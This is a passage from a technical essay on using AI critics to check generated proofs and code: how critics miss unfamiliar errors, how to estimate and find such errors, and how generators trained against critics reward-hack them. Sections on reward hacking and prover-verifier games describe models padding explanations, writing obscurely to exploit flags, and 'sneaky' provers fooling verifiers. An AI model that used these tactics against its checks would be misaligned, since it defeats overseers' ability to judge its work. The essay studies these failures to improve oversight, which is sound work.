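Some developers already make this assumption. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one developer warned that reviewers may ignore problems because they think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". In a talk in November 2025, Trębacz said that people were starting to rely on OpenAI's reviewer to verify code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the developers surveyed worried that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower.

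The experimental evidence is less direct. Yang and colleagues summarize a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews redirected the experts' attention and helped them find more minor problems, but didn't help them find additional serious ones, save time or feel more confident. The study didn't measure how much less people find after a review with no comments, which would require giving them flawed code with and without a clean review.

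A company can run that experiment on its own staff by occasionally giving reviewers a change with a known bug that the critic missed, then removing the bug before the code goes into use. If reviewers catch fewer of these bugs than they do in changes the critic hasn't reviewed, they are relying on the critic too much.

Reviewers can also write down their own findings before they see the critic's. This prevents a clean review from influencing their first reading and provides the separate lists that capture-recapture requires. It takes more of their time, so it may be practical only for important outputs or a random sample.

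It might also help if the critic stated what it checked and what share of known bugs it catches in similar code, instead of just "no issues found". Yang and colleagues found that models did worse on large changes and on bugs that reviewers can't see from the changed lines alone, so people could read those changes more carefully even when the critic finds no error. Pereira and colleagues recommend testing an automated reviewer on known defects before using it, and argue that current ones should assist human reviewers but not decide alone whether to accept code.

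These remedies are plausible but largely untested. The developers surveyed for *Level Up!* had useful ways to handle imprecise or badly presented AI comments, but none for over-reliance. Trębacz's team uses the number of bugs that get past the reviewer as a rough measure of over-reliance, though it can only count bugs that someone later notices. She said that the problem was not yet prominent.

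## Detecting kinds of error absent from the training reviews

A critic's training reviews contain only errors that a generator had already made and an expert had noticed. Later outputs can contain others. Suppose a critic has learned from reviews of algebra proofs, some of which forgot a case. It could then meet three kinds of unfamiliar error:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| A familiar error in a new subject | A geometry proof covers acute triangles and forgets obtuse ones |
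| A new type that reviewers would recognize | A proof is circular: step 60 relies on step 140, which relies on step 60 |
| A new type that reviewers would miss too | A proof uses a published theorem that is false in a rare case, and experts trust the reference |

Reviews of geometry proofs would teach the critic to catch the forgotten triangles, and reviews of circular proofs would teach it to catch circularity. More reviews by the same experts would not teach it to catch the false theorem, because the experts would mark the proof as correct.

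An expert who trusts the reference in a one-day review might check it if she had a week, so reviewers with more time can recognize errors they would otherwise miss.

### Why a critic can be confident and wrong

A critic's confidence comes from what it learned about earlier outputs. It may have learned to look for missing cases when an algebra proof contains a phrase such as "let *n* be even". A geometry proof has no such phrase, so the critic may pass it with high confidence. Every step in a circular proof follows from the results it cites, and no training example rewarded the critic for checking where those results came from. The training reviews may even have rewarded the critic for passing proofs similar to that of the false theorem. Its high confidence then accurately predicts that the reviewers would accept the proof, even though the proof is wrong.

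In *PAIR*, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) found a clear example of misplaced confidence. They studied a language model agent that used tools over several steps, and used probes to judge from its internal activity whether its latest step was correct. They trained the probes on attempts with no earlier mistakes, then tested them on attempts that already contained one.

An agent that misreads a Thursday meeting as Tuesday could next book a room for Tuesday, which fits the mistake, or correct the date. In a test built from such pairs of next steps, all three probes that read the model's hidden states (its internal representation of the text) performed at or below chance. They tended to rate the step that continued the mistake above the one that corrected it. They had learned to recognize steps that fit what came before, which identifies correct steps only when everything before is correct.

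A confidence threshold set using old reviews does not protect against new kinds of error. Suppose a critic passes a proof when it is at least 90% confident that the proof is sound, and old reviews show that 1% of the proofs it passes are flawed. A new generator then starts writing circular proofs, which make up 3% of its output, and the critic passes them all with 97% confidence. About 4% of passed proofs are now flawed, but the developer's estimate is still 1%. Raising the threshold to 95% would send more sound proofs to experts without stopping any of the circular ones.

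Statistical guarantees based on old reviews fail in the same way. The developer can restore the guarantees for geometry proofs or circular arguments by collecting new reviews and resetting the threshold. That doesn't work for errors the experts miss, because they would mark proofs containing those errors as sound in the new reviews too.

### Evidence on transfer

Critics catch some errors outside the material they trained on. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT, OpenAI's code critic, on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low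 ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

This shows that a critic trained on code can find real errors in other kinds of work, including ones that a first reader overlooked. How many errors it missed is unknown, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. About three quarters of those reports did not lead to a much lower rating.

Xi and colleagues tested their mathematical critic, Critique-RL, on two sets of questions that it had not trained on. SVAMP contains school-level word problems, while TheoremQA requires university-level theorems. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter generator was right with and without the critic's help:

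| Questions | Used in training | Without critic | With critic | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Yes | 45.7% | 58.4% | 12.7 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 75.7% | 87.7% | 12.1 |
| AQuA | Yes | 63.4% | 65.8% | 2.4 |
| SVAMP | No | 80.3% | 89.7% | 9.4 |
| TheoremQA | No | 19.4% | 21.4% | 2.0 |

The average gain was 9.0 points on familiar datasets and 5.7 on new ones. But SVAMP is a weak test of transfer because it resembles GSM8K, which was in the training data. The small gain on TheoremQA is hard to interpret because the critic may have found errors that the generator could not fix. The critic also helped little on AQuA, although it had trained on similar questions.

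Results from 2025 and 2026 are just as mixed. Kim and colleagues trained several reward methods on tool-using tasks and applied them unchanged to questions that require combining facts from several documents. Their method, PAIR, ranked first of 16. It corrects a hidden-state probe using attention patterns, which show which parts of the text the model draws on at each step. Methods that used attention patterns generally transferred better than those using hidden states alone.

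A checker applied to a new task can also do worse than random selection. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a model trained to tell correct image captions from ones with planted errors. When this model picked the best of 12 generated images for each of 160 difficult prompts, 70.0% of its picks passed an automatic check, compared with 76.5% for random picks. Both the type of error and the type of output had changed, so the test cannot show which change caused the failure.

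Models can do worse on harder material even when the task stays the same, as Goo and colleagues' citation checker did and as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Sedoc and colleagues' tests.

### Withholding one error type

An ordinary test puts some reviews aside at random and measures the critic on them. Every common error type then appears in both the training and the test data, so the score says little about new types. A leave-one-type-out test simulates a new type by hiding a known one:

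1. Experts sort the recorded errors into types.
2. The developer removes every example of one type, such as missing cases, from the training data.
3. The developer trains a critic on the rest and measures its recall on missing cases in proofs it has not seen.
4. For comparison, a critic trained on all the types takes the same test.
5. The developer repeats this for each type.

Suppose a critic trained on all the reviews catches 40 of 50 missing-case errors, and one trained without reviews of that error type catches 15. Recall falls from 80% to 30%, so the critic relies heavily on having seen this type of error in the reviews. If recall had fallen only to 78%, the critic would have been catching these errors through something it learned from other errors or from its original training.

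For a fair comparison, both critics should raise false alarms at the same rate, and they should get credit only for reporting the missing case, not for reporting another error in the same proof.

Kim and colleagues ran a version of this test on PAIR. They report AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random correct step higher than a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

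| Withheld type | Incorrect steps in test | AUROC with type withheld | AUROC with all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 54 | 0.906 | 0.926 |
| Misread tool output | 52 | 0.924 | 0.931 |
| Misuse of a tool | 22 | 0.851 | 0.875 |
| Outdated memory | 10 | 0.874 | 0.892 |

Withholding two of the four error types at once lowered AUROC by at most 0.032. This is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers withheld the types only from PAIR's second stage, which corrects the probe, and all the errors occurred on the same kinds of task. The test sets were also small, especially for outdated memory. AUROC measures ranking, so recall at a fixed threshold could have fallen more.

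The same design can test whether the critic catches familiar errors in a new subject if the developer withholds all geometry proofs from training instead of one error type. It cannot show whether the critic catches errors that reviewers miss, because someone must recognize an error type before the developer can withhold it.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next error will belong to a type nobody has recorded. I. J. Good published it in 1953, drawing on wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The estimate is

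*f*₁/*n*,

where *n* is the number of recorded errors and *f*₁ is the number whose type appears exactly once. If 15 of 500 recorded errors belong to types seen once, the next error has about a 15/500 = 3% chance of being a new type.

This works because an error picked at random from the 500 has a 3% chance of being one of the 15, the only errors whose type doesn't appear among the other 499. The next error will be compared with the 500 already recorded in nearly the same way, so the chance that its type is new is also about 3%.

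*STADS* (2018) applies this to software testing by treating each kind of program behavior as a species that a tester might discover. The inverse of the estimate gives the expected wait for a discovery, so experts here would have to record about 33 more errors, on average, to find a new type.

New types of error matter more as a critic improves, even if they make up only 3% of all errors. Suppose a critic catches 80% of familiar errors and none of the new ones. Out of 100 errors, it misses about 19 familiar ones and 3 new ones, so new types account for 13% of the errors it misses. If it catches 95% of familiar errors, that share rises to 38%. A leave-one-type-out test provides a more realistic estimate of recall on new types than assuming it is zero. If average recall on withheld types is 30%, the critic will miss about 70% of the new 3%, or 2.1% of all errors.

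A type of error that appears only once in the training data may be almost as hard for a critic as a new one. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the idea from unseen situations to those a system has seen too rarely. By Good and Turing's method, types seen exactly once account for about 2*f*₂/*n* of future errors, where *f*₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If *f*₂ is 10, that is 2 × 10/500 = 4%. Together with the 3% for unseen types, about 7% of future errors would belong to types with at most one training example.

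A smoothed version of the method can predict how many new types would appear in a larger sample. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses such a version to estimate how much of a language model's knowledge has not yet appeared in its answers.

### What the Good-Turing estimate assumes

The estimate assumes that the recorded errors are independent draws from the same source as future errors. Errors that a critic or a red team went looking for don't meet this assumption, so a developer should count only those from random reviews. The estimate also goes out of date when the generator changes.

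Errors within one proof are rarely independent. If a proof repeats an unusual mistake ten times and no other proof contains it, that type of error looks common, which lowers the estimate of how often new types appear. Counting each type at most once per proof avoids this, but the estimate is then of new types per proof rather than per error.

Experts also have to decide what counts as one type. If they file 5 of the 15 unusual errors under broader types they already use, the estimate falls from 3% to 2% even though the proofs are the same. Leave-one-type-out tests can help them decide. If a critic catches errors of one type after training only on another, the developer has little reason to count the two types separately.

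Even with suitable data, the estimate is uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee that holds whatever the true frequencies are. With probability 1 − *γ*, the estimate is within

1/*n* + 2.42 × √(ln(4/*γ*)/*n*)

of the true chance. For 500 errors and 95% confidence, this is about 23 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a true figure as high as 26%. The typical error is much smaller. *STADS* cites a result that the mean squared error is below 1/*n*, which limits the root-mean-square error to about 4.5 points here.

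The most serious limitation is that experts can record only the errors they notice. If a tenth of all errors are of types they always miss, those errors never enter the 500 and don't affect the estimate. The 3% is the chance that the next error the experts notice will be of a new type.

A developer can also apply the method before anyone has found an error. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance of new behavior then puts an upper limit on the chance of a failure, since the first failure would be new behavior. Similarly, a developer could sort 1,000 proofs by their main technique. If 40 each use a technique that appears in no other proof, the next proof has about a 4% chance of using one that is new to the critic. This shows how often the critic has to judge proofs that use unfamiliar techniques, but not whether it will fail on them.

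### Random audits by fresh experts

Estimating how many new types exist does not reveal what they are. Four methods can help find them:

| Method | Familiar error in a new subject | New type that reviewers recognize | Type that reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits by fresh experts | Yes, if common enough | Yes, if common enough | Only if the fresh experts notice it |
| Disagreement between models | Yes, if the second model knows the subject | Yes, if the second model notices it | Only if someone can confirm the objection |
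| Unusual internal activity | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only if the reference outputs do not contain it |
| Red teams | Yes | Yes, if someone thinks of it | Yes, if someone thinks of it |

In a random audit, experts check a random sample of the outputs the critic passed. They should not see the critic's verdict or reasoning. Of the four methods, only this one requires no assumption about what a new error looks like or how a model responds to it.

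An audit can use fresh experts, meaning people who did not write the training reviews. A specialist in another field may question a theorem that the original reviewers take for granted. The audit can also allow more time per output than the original reviews did, or require a formal proof of the most important steps. Either change can expose errors that the critic learned to pass because its reviewers passed them.

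McAleese and colleagues' second raters gave low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers, which shows that even a repeat check by people from a similar background can find serious problems. Reviewers found such problems four times as often in answers that CriticGPT had criticized. Checking the answers a critic flags is therefore a good use of reviewers' time, but it cannot find errors the critic does not flag.

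The main weakness of random audits is that they usually miss rare errors. If a new type of error affects 1% of passed proofs, experts must read 299 proofs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. One expert reading a proof a day would need more than a working year. Fresh experts who have the same training and trust the same references as the original reviewers may also pass an affected proof again.

### Disagreement between different models

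A second model can direct experts to suspicious outputs without any labels. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprised one model is by another's answer. The second model reads the question and the answer, and the developer records the probability *p* that it gave to each token before reading it. The measure, called cross-model perplexity, is

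exp(−average of ln *p*).

Suppose an answer has three tokens. If the second model gave each a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1. If it gave the last one only 0.001, the perplexity is about 10.7. A related measure, cross-model entropy, measures how uncertain the second model was at each point, regardless of which token the generator chose. Both measures need only one pass of the second model over the answer, which takes much less compute than generating one.

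The researchers tested seven small open models in pairs, with up to 8 billion parameters each. They compared these measures with the generator's own uncertainty about its answer. The table shows average AUROC, here the probability that a wrong answer looks more suspicious than a right one:

| Task | Better cross-model measure | Generator's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 0.727 (perplexity) | 0.595 |
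| TriviaQA with a supporting text | 0.743 (entropy) | 0.732 |
| TriviaQA without a text | 0.750 (perplexity) | 0.779 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.623 (perplexity) | 0.584 |

The method did best on MMLU, where generators were often confidently wrong. In the most striking pair, the generator OLMo-7B's own uncertainty detected errors at about chance (AUROC 0.503), while Qwen-7B's surprise reached 0.896. The second model did not need to be much stronger on this test, because models from different families made different confident mistakes. On TriviaQA, a stronger second model helped, because detecting errors required facts that the generator lacked.

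When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of perplexity fell to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The two models' accuracies differed by only one percentage point, and Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that both models share. Mistral's own uncertainty, which a developer relying on disagreement alone would have ignored, still reached an AUROC of 0.847.

The weak result on arithmetic suggests that perplexity may also miss errors in long proofs. If every token in a 1,000-token proof has a probability of 0.9, lowering one token's probability to 0.001 raises the perplexity only from 1.111 to 1.119. Checking each step separately would make such a token easier to notice. Another option is to have the second model solve the problem and compare final answers. On pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five points, this raised the AUROC on arithmetic from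 0.62 to 0.90 but required more computation. It is less useful for proofs, since two correct proofs of the same theorem can look very different.

Simply asking the second model whether the answer was correct worked badly, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.53 on three of the four tasks. These were small models that had not been trained as critics, so a trained critic would probably do better.

The second model should not be trained on human reviews if it is meant to find errors the reviewers miss, because it may learn to pass the same errors. Disagreement between the two models can then direct an expert to a suspicious step, but she still has to work out which model is right. She should also expect false alarms, since the second model may flag an argument that is unusual but sound.

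### Unusual internal activity

A critic may process an unfamiliar output differently even if it passes the output as confidently as usual. Developers can look for this by recording the critic's internal activity on a set of trusted outputs and flagging later outputs that produce unusual activity. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the more ambitious idea of flagging cases where a model's output looks good for a different reason than usual.

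A common measure of unusualness is the Mahalanobis distance. For activity *x*, it is

√((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)),

where *μ* is the average activity on trusted outputs and Σ describes how its parts vary together. Suppose two internal values both average 0, have a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, 2) fits this pattern and has a distance of about 2. The point (2, −2) is just as far from the average in ordinary terms, but it breaks the pattern and has a distance of about 9.

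Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), using models they had trained to behave in two ways. A model answered as well as it could when a question contained a name from one group, and used a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. Detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from the first group. They then had to tell when the model was using the faulty rule on harder questions with new names from both groups.

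| Task | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best detector | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The numbers are again AUROC. Some detectors were perfect on arithmetic, but average detectors were near chance on sentiment, and no detector worked on every model and task. The best detectors also look better here than they would in practice, because the researchers could identify them only after seeing the results. An accidental difference between the easy and hard population questions may have made that task harder. Nearly all the easy answers were "true", while the hard ones used to test normal behavior were all "false".

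Using several detectors did not help much. Those that read the models' activity directly nearly always succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the model affected its answer sometimes did slightly better than chance where the others failed, but simply combining the two kinds gave no improvement.

A detector can also raise an alarm when the answer is right. The detectors were about as good at spotting the faulty rule when it happened to give the right answer as when it didn't. They could also react to harmless differences. In an earlier version of the test, each group contained only one name, so a detector could do well by noticing an unfamiliar name. Detection became harder on most tasks once the researchers added more names. Similarly, a detector for proofs might flag every geometry proof because the trusted proofs were all in algebra.

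In principle, this method needs no human to recognize the error. But if the trusted outputs already contain an error that reviewers missed, the detector learns to treat that error as normal. A researcher at ARC, an organization that studies AI alignment, also writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. ARC has mostly put the method aside while it works on understanding why models perform well.

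For now, unusual activity is best used to choose outputs for expert review. Developers should check whether experts find more errors in the flagged outputs than in a random sample of the same size. If experts find about as many in both, the detector is no better than choosing outputs at random.

### Red teams that plant novel errors

A red team looks for a system's weaknesses. To test a critic, the team inserts errors of types missing from the training reviews into sound outputs and checks which errors the critic misses. The team knows where each error is, so it doesn't depend on reviewers to find it. It can also give the same outputs to experts. If both the experts and the critic miss an error, the team has found a type that ordinary reviews would never have taught the critic to catch.

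Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind for AI research. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to catch them with AI assistance. They would then catalogue the errors that different review methods miss and how serious those errors are. An AI red team could also invent mistakes that people would not think of, although it might overlook the same kinds of error as the critic.

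CriticGPT's developers asked contractors to plant bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. The team twice replaced the critic with a newer one, so contractors had to keep finding new weaknesses. To check that the changes were not obvious, the team also trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code, and small models struggled to do so. Without such a check, a critic could score well by recognizing signs of editing instead of errors.

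Planted errors may still differ from the ones a generator makes. In the image-caption study, a reward model trained on the generator's own mistakes scored lower on a standard benchmark (0.615) than two trained on planted errors (0.669 and 0.682). But when the researchers used the models to choose among the generator's captions, only the one trained on the generator's mistakes selected captions with fewer invented details than the generator's default captions.

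Red teams are good at showing that a critic can miss a certain type of error, but not how often the generator makes that type of error. A critic that catches every planted error may still miss a type that nobody on the team has imagined.

### From an odd case to a retrained critic

Suppose a generator writes a circular proof. Step 60 uses a bound whose proof is deferred to step 140, and step 140 proves the bound using the result of step 60. The critic's training reviews contain no circular proofs, so the critic passes this one with 97% confidence. These numbers are invented.

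1. A second model, which has not trained on the reviews, finds step 140 surprising. The developer sends the proof to experts along with 19 other odd cases and 20 random passes for comparison. The experts do not know which is which.
2. An expert reads the whole proof and discovers the circle. A second expert confirms it. Of the other 19 odd cases, 14 are sound and 5 contain familiar errors.
3. The experts add a new label, "circular dependence", for a step that relies on a result whose proof relies on that step. They also note what does not count. In a proof by induction, a statement about one number may rely on the same statement about a smaller number, which is legitimate.
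4. The experts check some old reviews for circular proofs that earlier reviewers had passed. Leaving those labels unchanged would teach the critic two contradictory lessons.
5. The developer looks for more examples, since one is not enough for training. A short program lists which results each step uses and searches for loops. Experts confirm 60 circular proofs, and a red team writes another 60 in other subjects.
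6. The developer keeps 20 of the naturally occurring examples for testing and trains the critic on the other 100, together with the old reviews. No problem appears in both sets.
7. The developer tests the new critic on circular proofs, older types of error and sound proofs that look similar.

Finding more examples of errors that a simple program cannot detect may require a model. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find data worth evaluating. A similar tool could look for outputs that resemble the few examples experts have confirmed.

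The first retest shows that the critic has learned too broad a rule:

| Test | Old critic | First retraining | With added induction proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular proofs caught, of 20 | 2 | 17 | 16 |
| Older errors caught, of 200 | 160 | 158 | 159 |
| Sound induction proofs rejected, of 50 | 2 | 15 | 3 |

After the first retraining, the critic catches most circular proofs but also rejects 30% of sound induction proofs. The developer adds other sound induction proofs to the training data and trains again, which removes most of these false alarms. The final recall is 80%, but the test has only 20 circular proofs, so the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 94%. If the developer had tested several more versions on the same 20 proofs, a fair result would require a fresh set.

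Retraining on known failures has produced modest gains. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes a model that grades other models' answers. Its accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.4% after its developers added training examples aimed at failures they had identified.

The loop works for circular proofs because an expert recognizes the error once she sees it. If she had missed it, the developer would have added the proof to the training data as a sound example, and retraining would have made the critic more confident in passing similar proofs. When the second model keeps objecting to a step that an expert has passed, the developer can get a longer review from another specialist or try to check the step formally. If neither shows whether the step is valid, the proof should go into the training data as "cannot verify" instead of "pass".

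## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the critic

When a developer uses a critic's verdicts as a reward to train a generator, the outputs that the critic later checks change. Training reduces the errors that the critic reports, but the reward does not penalize the ones it misses. Recall measured before training may therefore greatly overstate the critic's recall afterwards.

### How the mix of errors shifts

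Suppose a generator writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 omit a case, 100 others misapply a theorem and 800 are sound. The critic catches 90% of the missing cases and 10% of the misapplied theorems, and raises no false alarms. The developer keeps the proofs that pass and trains the generator to write more like them. If each round of training exactly reproduces the mix of proofs that passed, the numbers per 1,000 proofs are:

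| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs with a missing case | 100 | 11 | 1 |
| Proofs with a misapplied theorem | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Proofs that pass | 900 | 980 | 990 |
| Critic's recall | 50% | 18% | 11% |

About 9% of the generator's proofs are now flawed, down from 20%. But the critic's recall has fallen from 50% to 11%, although the critic hasn't changed. A developer who still assumed a recall of 50% would see 10 reported errors in 1,000 proofs and estimate that 20 proofs are flawed, when 93 are.

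In this example, training only filters out errors, but reinforcement learning can also replace one error with another. If the generator can't prove a missing case, it might cover the gap by citing a theorem that doesn't quite apply. If it did this in all 100 proofs with a missing case, 200 proofs would still be flawed, but the pass rate would rise from 90% to 98%.

### Rising scores and falling quality

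A model is reward hacking when it earns more reward while the quality that the reward was meant to measure falls. Researchers can observe this directly only if they know the true quality of every output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where a program can calculate that quality. A model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request by citing features of the request, such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out exactly which features mattered. An explanation loses points for leaving out a relevant feature or citing an irrelevant one.

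They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the exact score and on scores from deliberately flawed verifiers. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start:

| What the verifier rewarded | Verifier's final score | True final score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the relevant features | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Enough features to determine the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.974 | 0.692 |
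| The right decision, whatever the explanation | 1.000 | 0.714 |

With the second and third verifiers, the model learned to pad its explanations. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The fourth verifier soon gave every attempt full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

Not every flaw did harm, since training on verdicts from a language model judge worked about as well as training on the exact score. Before training, the researchers had measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted which kind of failure would occur, but they did not reliably predict its size, which varied between replications. A developer could run a similar check on a critic, using expert reviews in place of the program.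 *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related testbed for open-ended tasks, which adds known biases to a verifier to study how they lead to reward hacking.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a more realistic case, in which a model answers medical and scientific questions and a verifier grades the answers against a checklist. Three judges from other model families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the answers but never supplied the reward. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the checklist items that the verifier had newly accepted and calculated the share that all three judges rejected:

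| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise with GPT-4o-mini could be due to the model running out of real improvements to make. But on a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger verifier kept improving.

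The types of mistake that the verifiers missed hardly changed during training. The verifiers accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, treated unstated claims as stated, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. This is consistent with the two-error example, because the researchers classified only errors that the verifier had missed, so their figures can't show whether the errors it caught became rarer. The result suggests that a generator can exploit a critic by making more of the kinds of error the critic already misses, without making new kinds.

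A more accurate verifier also can't make up for an incomplete checklist. Even with the stronger verifier, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise. A critic trained on expert reviews could have the same effect if the reviewers commented mostly on omissions.

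### Incentives created by the cannot-verify flag

The developer also has to decide what reward a cannot-verify flag should earn. Suppose a pass earns 1, a reported error earns 0 and a flag earns *f*. If the generator writes a flawed proof clearly, the critic reports the error 80% of the time and passes the proof otherwise, for an average reward of 0.2. If the generator writes the same proof obscurely, the critic flags it 90% of the time, reports the error 5% of the time and passes it 5% of the time. The average reward is then

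0.9 × *f* + 0.05.

If a flagged proof gets the same reward as a passed one, *f* is 1 and the obscure version gets 0.95. Obscurity increases the reward whenever *f* is above about 0.17. Training reinforces whichever style gets more reward, even if the generator doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Leaving flagged proofs out of training doesn't remove the incentive to be obscure, since a reported error makes similar proofs less likely while an omitted proof has no effect.

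A large penalty for flags creates the opposite problem. Suppose the generator can either write a sound proof of a difficult theorem or prove an easy special case. The special case always passes, but the developer gives it only half the full reward, 0.5. The critic passes 60% of the difficult proofs and flags the other 40%, so their average reward is 0.6 + 0.4 × *f*, where *f* is the reward for a flagged proof. If *f* is below −0.25, the generator gets more reward from the special case and learns to avoid the useful work.

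Any *f* between −0.25 and 0.17 avoids both problems here. But if the critic could pass only 30% of the difficult proofs, *f* would have to be above about 0.29 to make them worthwhile. The model would then also gain from writing obscurely, so no single reward for flags would avoid both problems.

Experts can solve this by settling a random share of the flags. Suppose *f* is 0.15 and experts review one flagged proof in ten. Each reviewed proof earns

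0.15 + 10 × (*H* − 0.15),

where *H* is 1 if the expert finds the proof sound and 0 if not. Flagged proofs then earn 1 on average if they are sound and 0 if they are flawed, as if experts had reviewed them all. The drawback is that single rewards range from −1.35 to 8.65, so training is noisier and needs more proofs. The method also can't help with proofs that no expert can settle.

The developer can also ask the generator to clarify a flagged step before giving the final reward.

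### Prover-verifier games

In 2024, OpenAI researchers tried to train a model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used school mathematics problems with known answers. The "prover" corresponds to the generator and the "verifier" to the critic. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's initial training compute. Each round had three steps:

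1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly.
3. The researchers added the prover's new solutions to the data for training the next verifier.

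OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) explains that a trick that fooled one verifier would no longer fool the next, so the sneaky prover had to find a new one, which took more training in later rounds. Early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain one small mistake in otherwise sound reasoning.

The researchers also tested whether people could judge the solutions in 45 seconds. When they trained a prover only to get correct answers, people made nearly twice as many errors judging its solutions as they did judging less optimized ones. The helpful prover's final solutions were as easy to judge as those it wrote before training, and more of them were correct. But its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility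 tax".

They also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score. The prover then learned to write wrong solutions that scored well, and its accuracy could fall below 20%. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally delayed the drop in accuracy, but the researchers found no clear evidence that it made the prover's solutions easier for people to judge.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the original gap as about 60% accuracy compared with 80%. They tried to close it by training two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers, and a translator then rewrites its solutions to be easy to check, without changing the answer. If the solver's answer is wrong, the translator loses reward for making it convincing. In their test, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and its translated solutions were right 56.9%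 of the time. A prover trained in the original way was right 22.3% of the time.

Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Their original-style prover wrote no separate reasoning before its solution, which may explain part of its low score. Both methods need problems with known answers, so for open problems a developer would have to rely on expert reviews or hope that the skill carries over.

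### Critics that help a weaker judge

A critic can also argue about a solution while another model decides the reward. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second copy of the model, acting as the critic, argued for or against the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge received only the first copy's defense of its solution.

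The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the solution for itself:

| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
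| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

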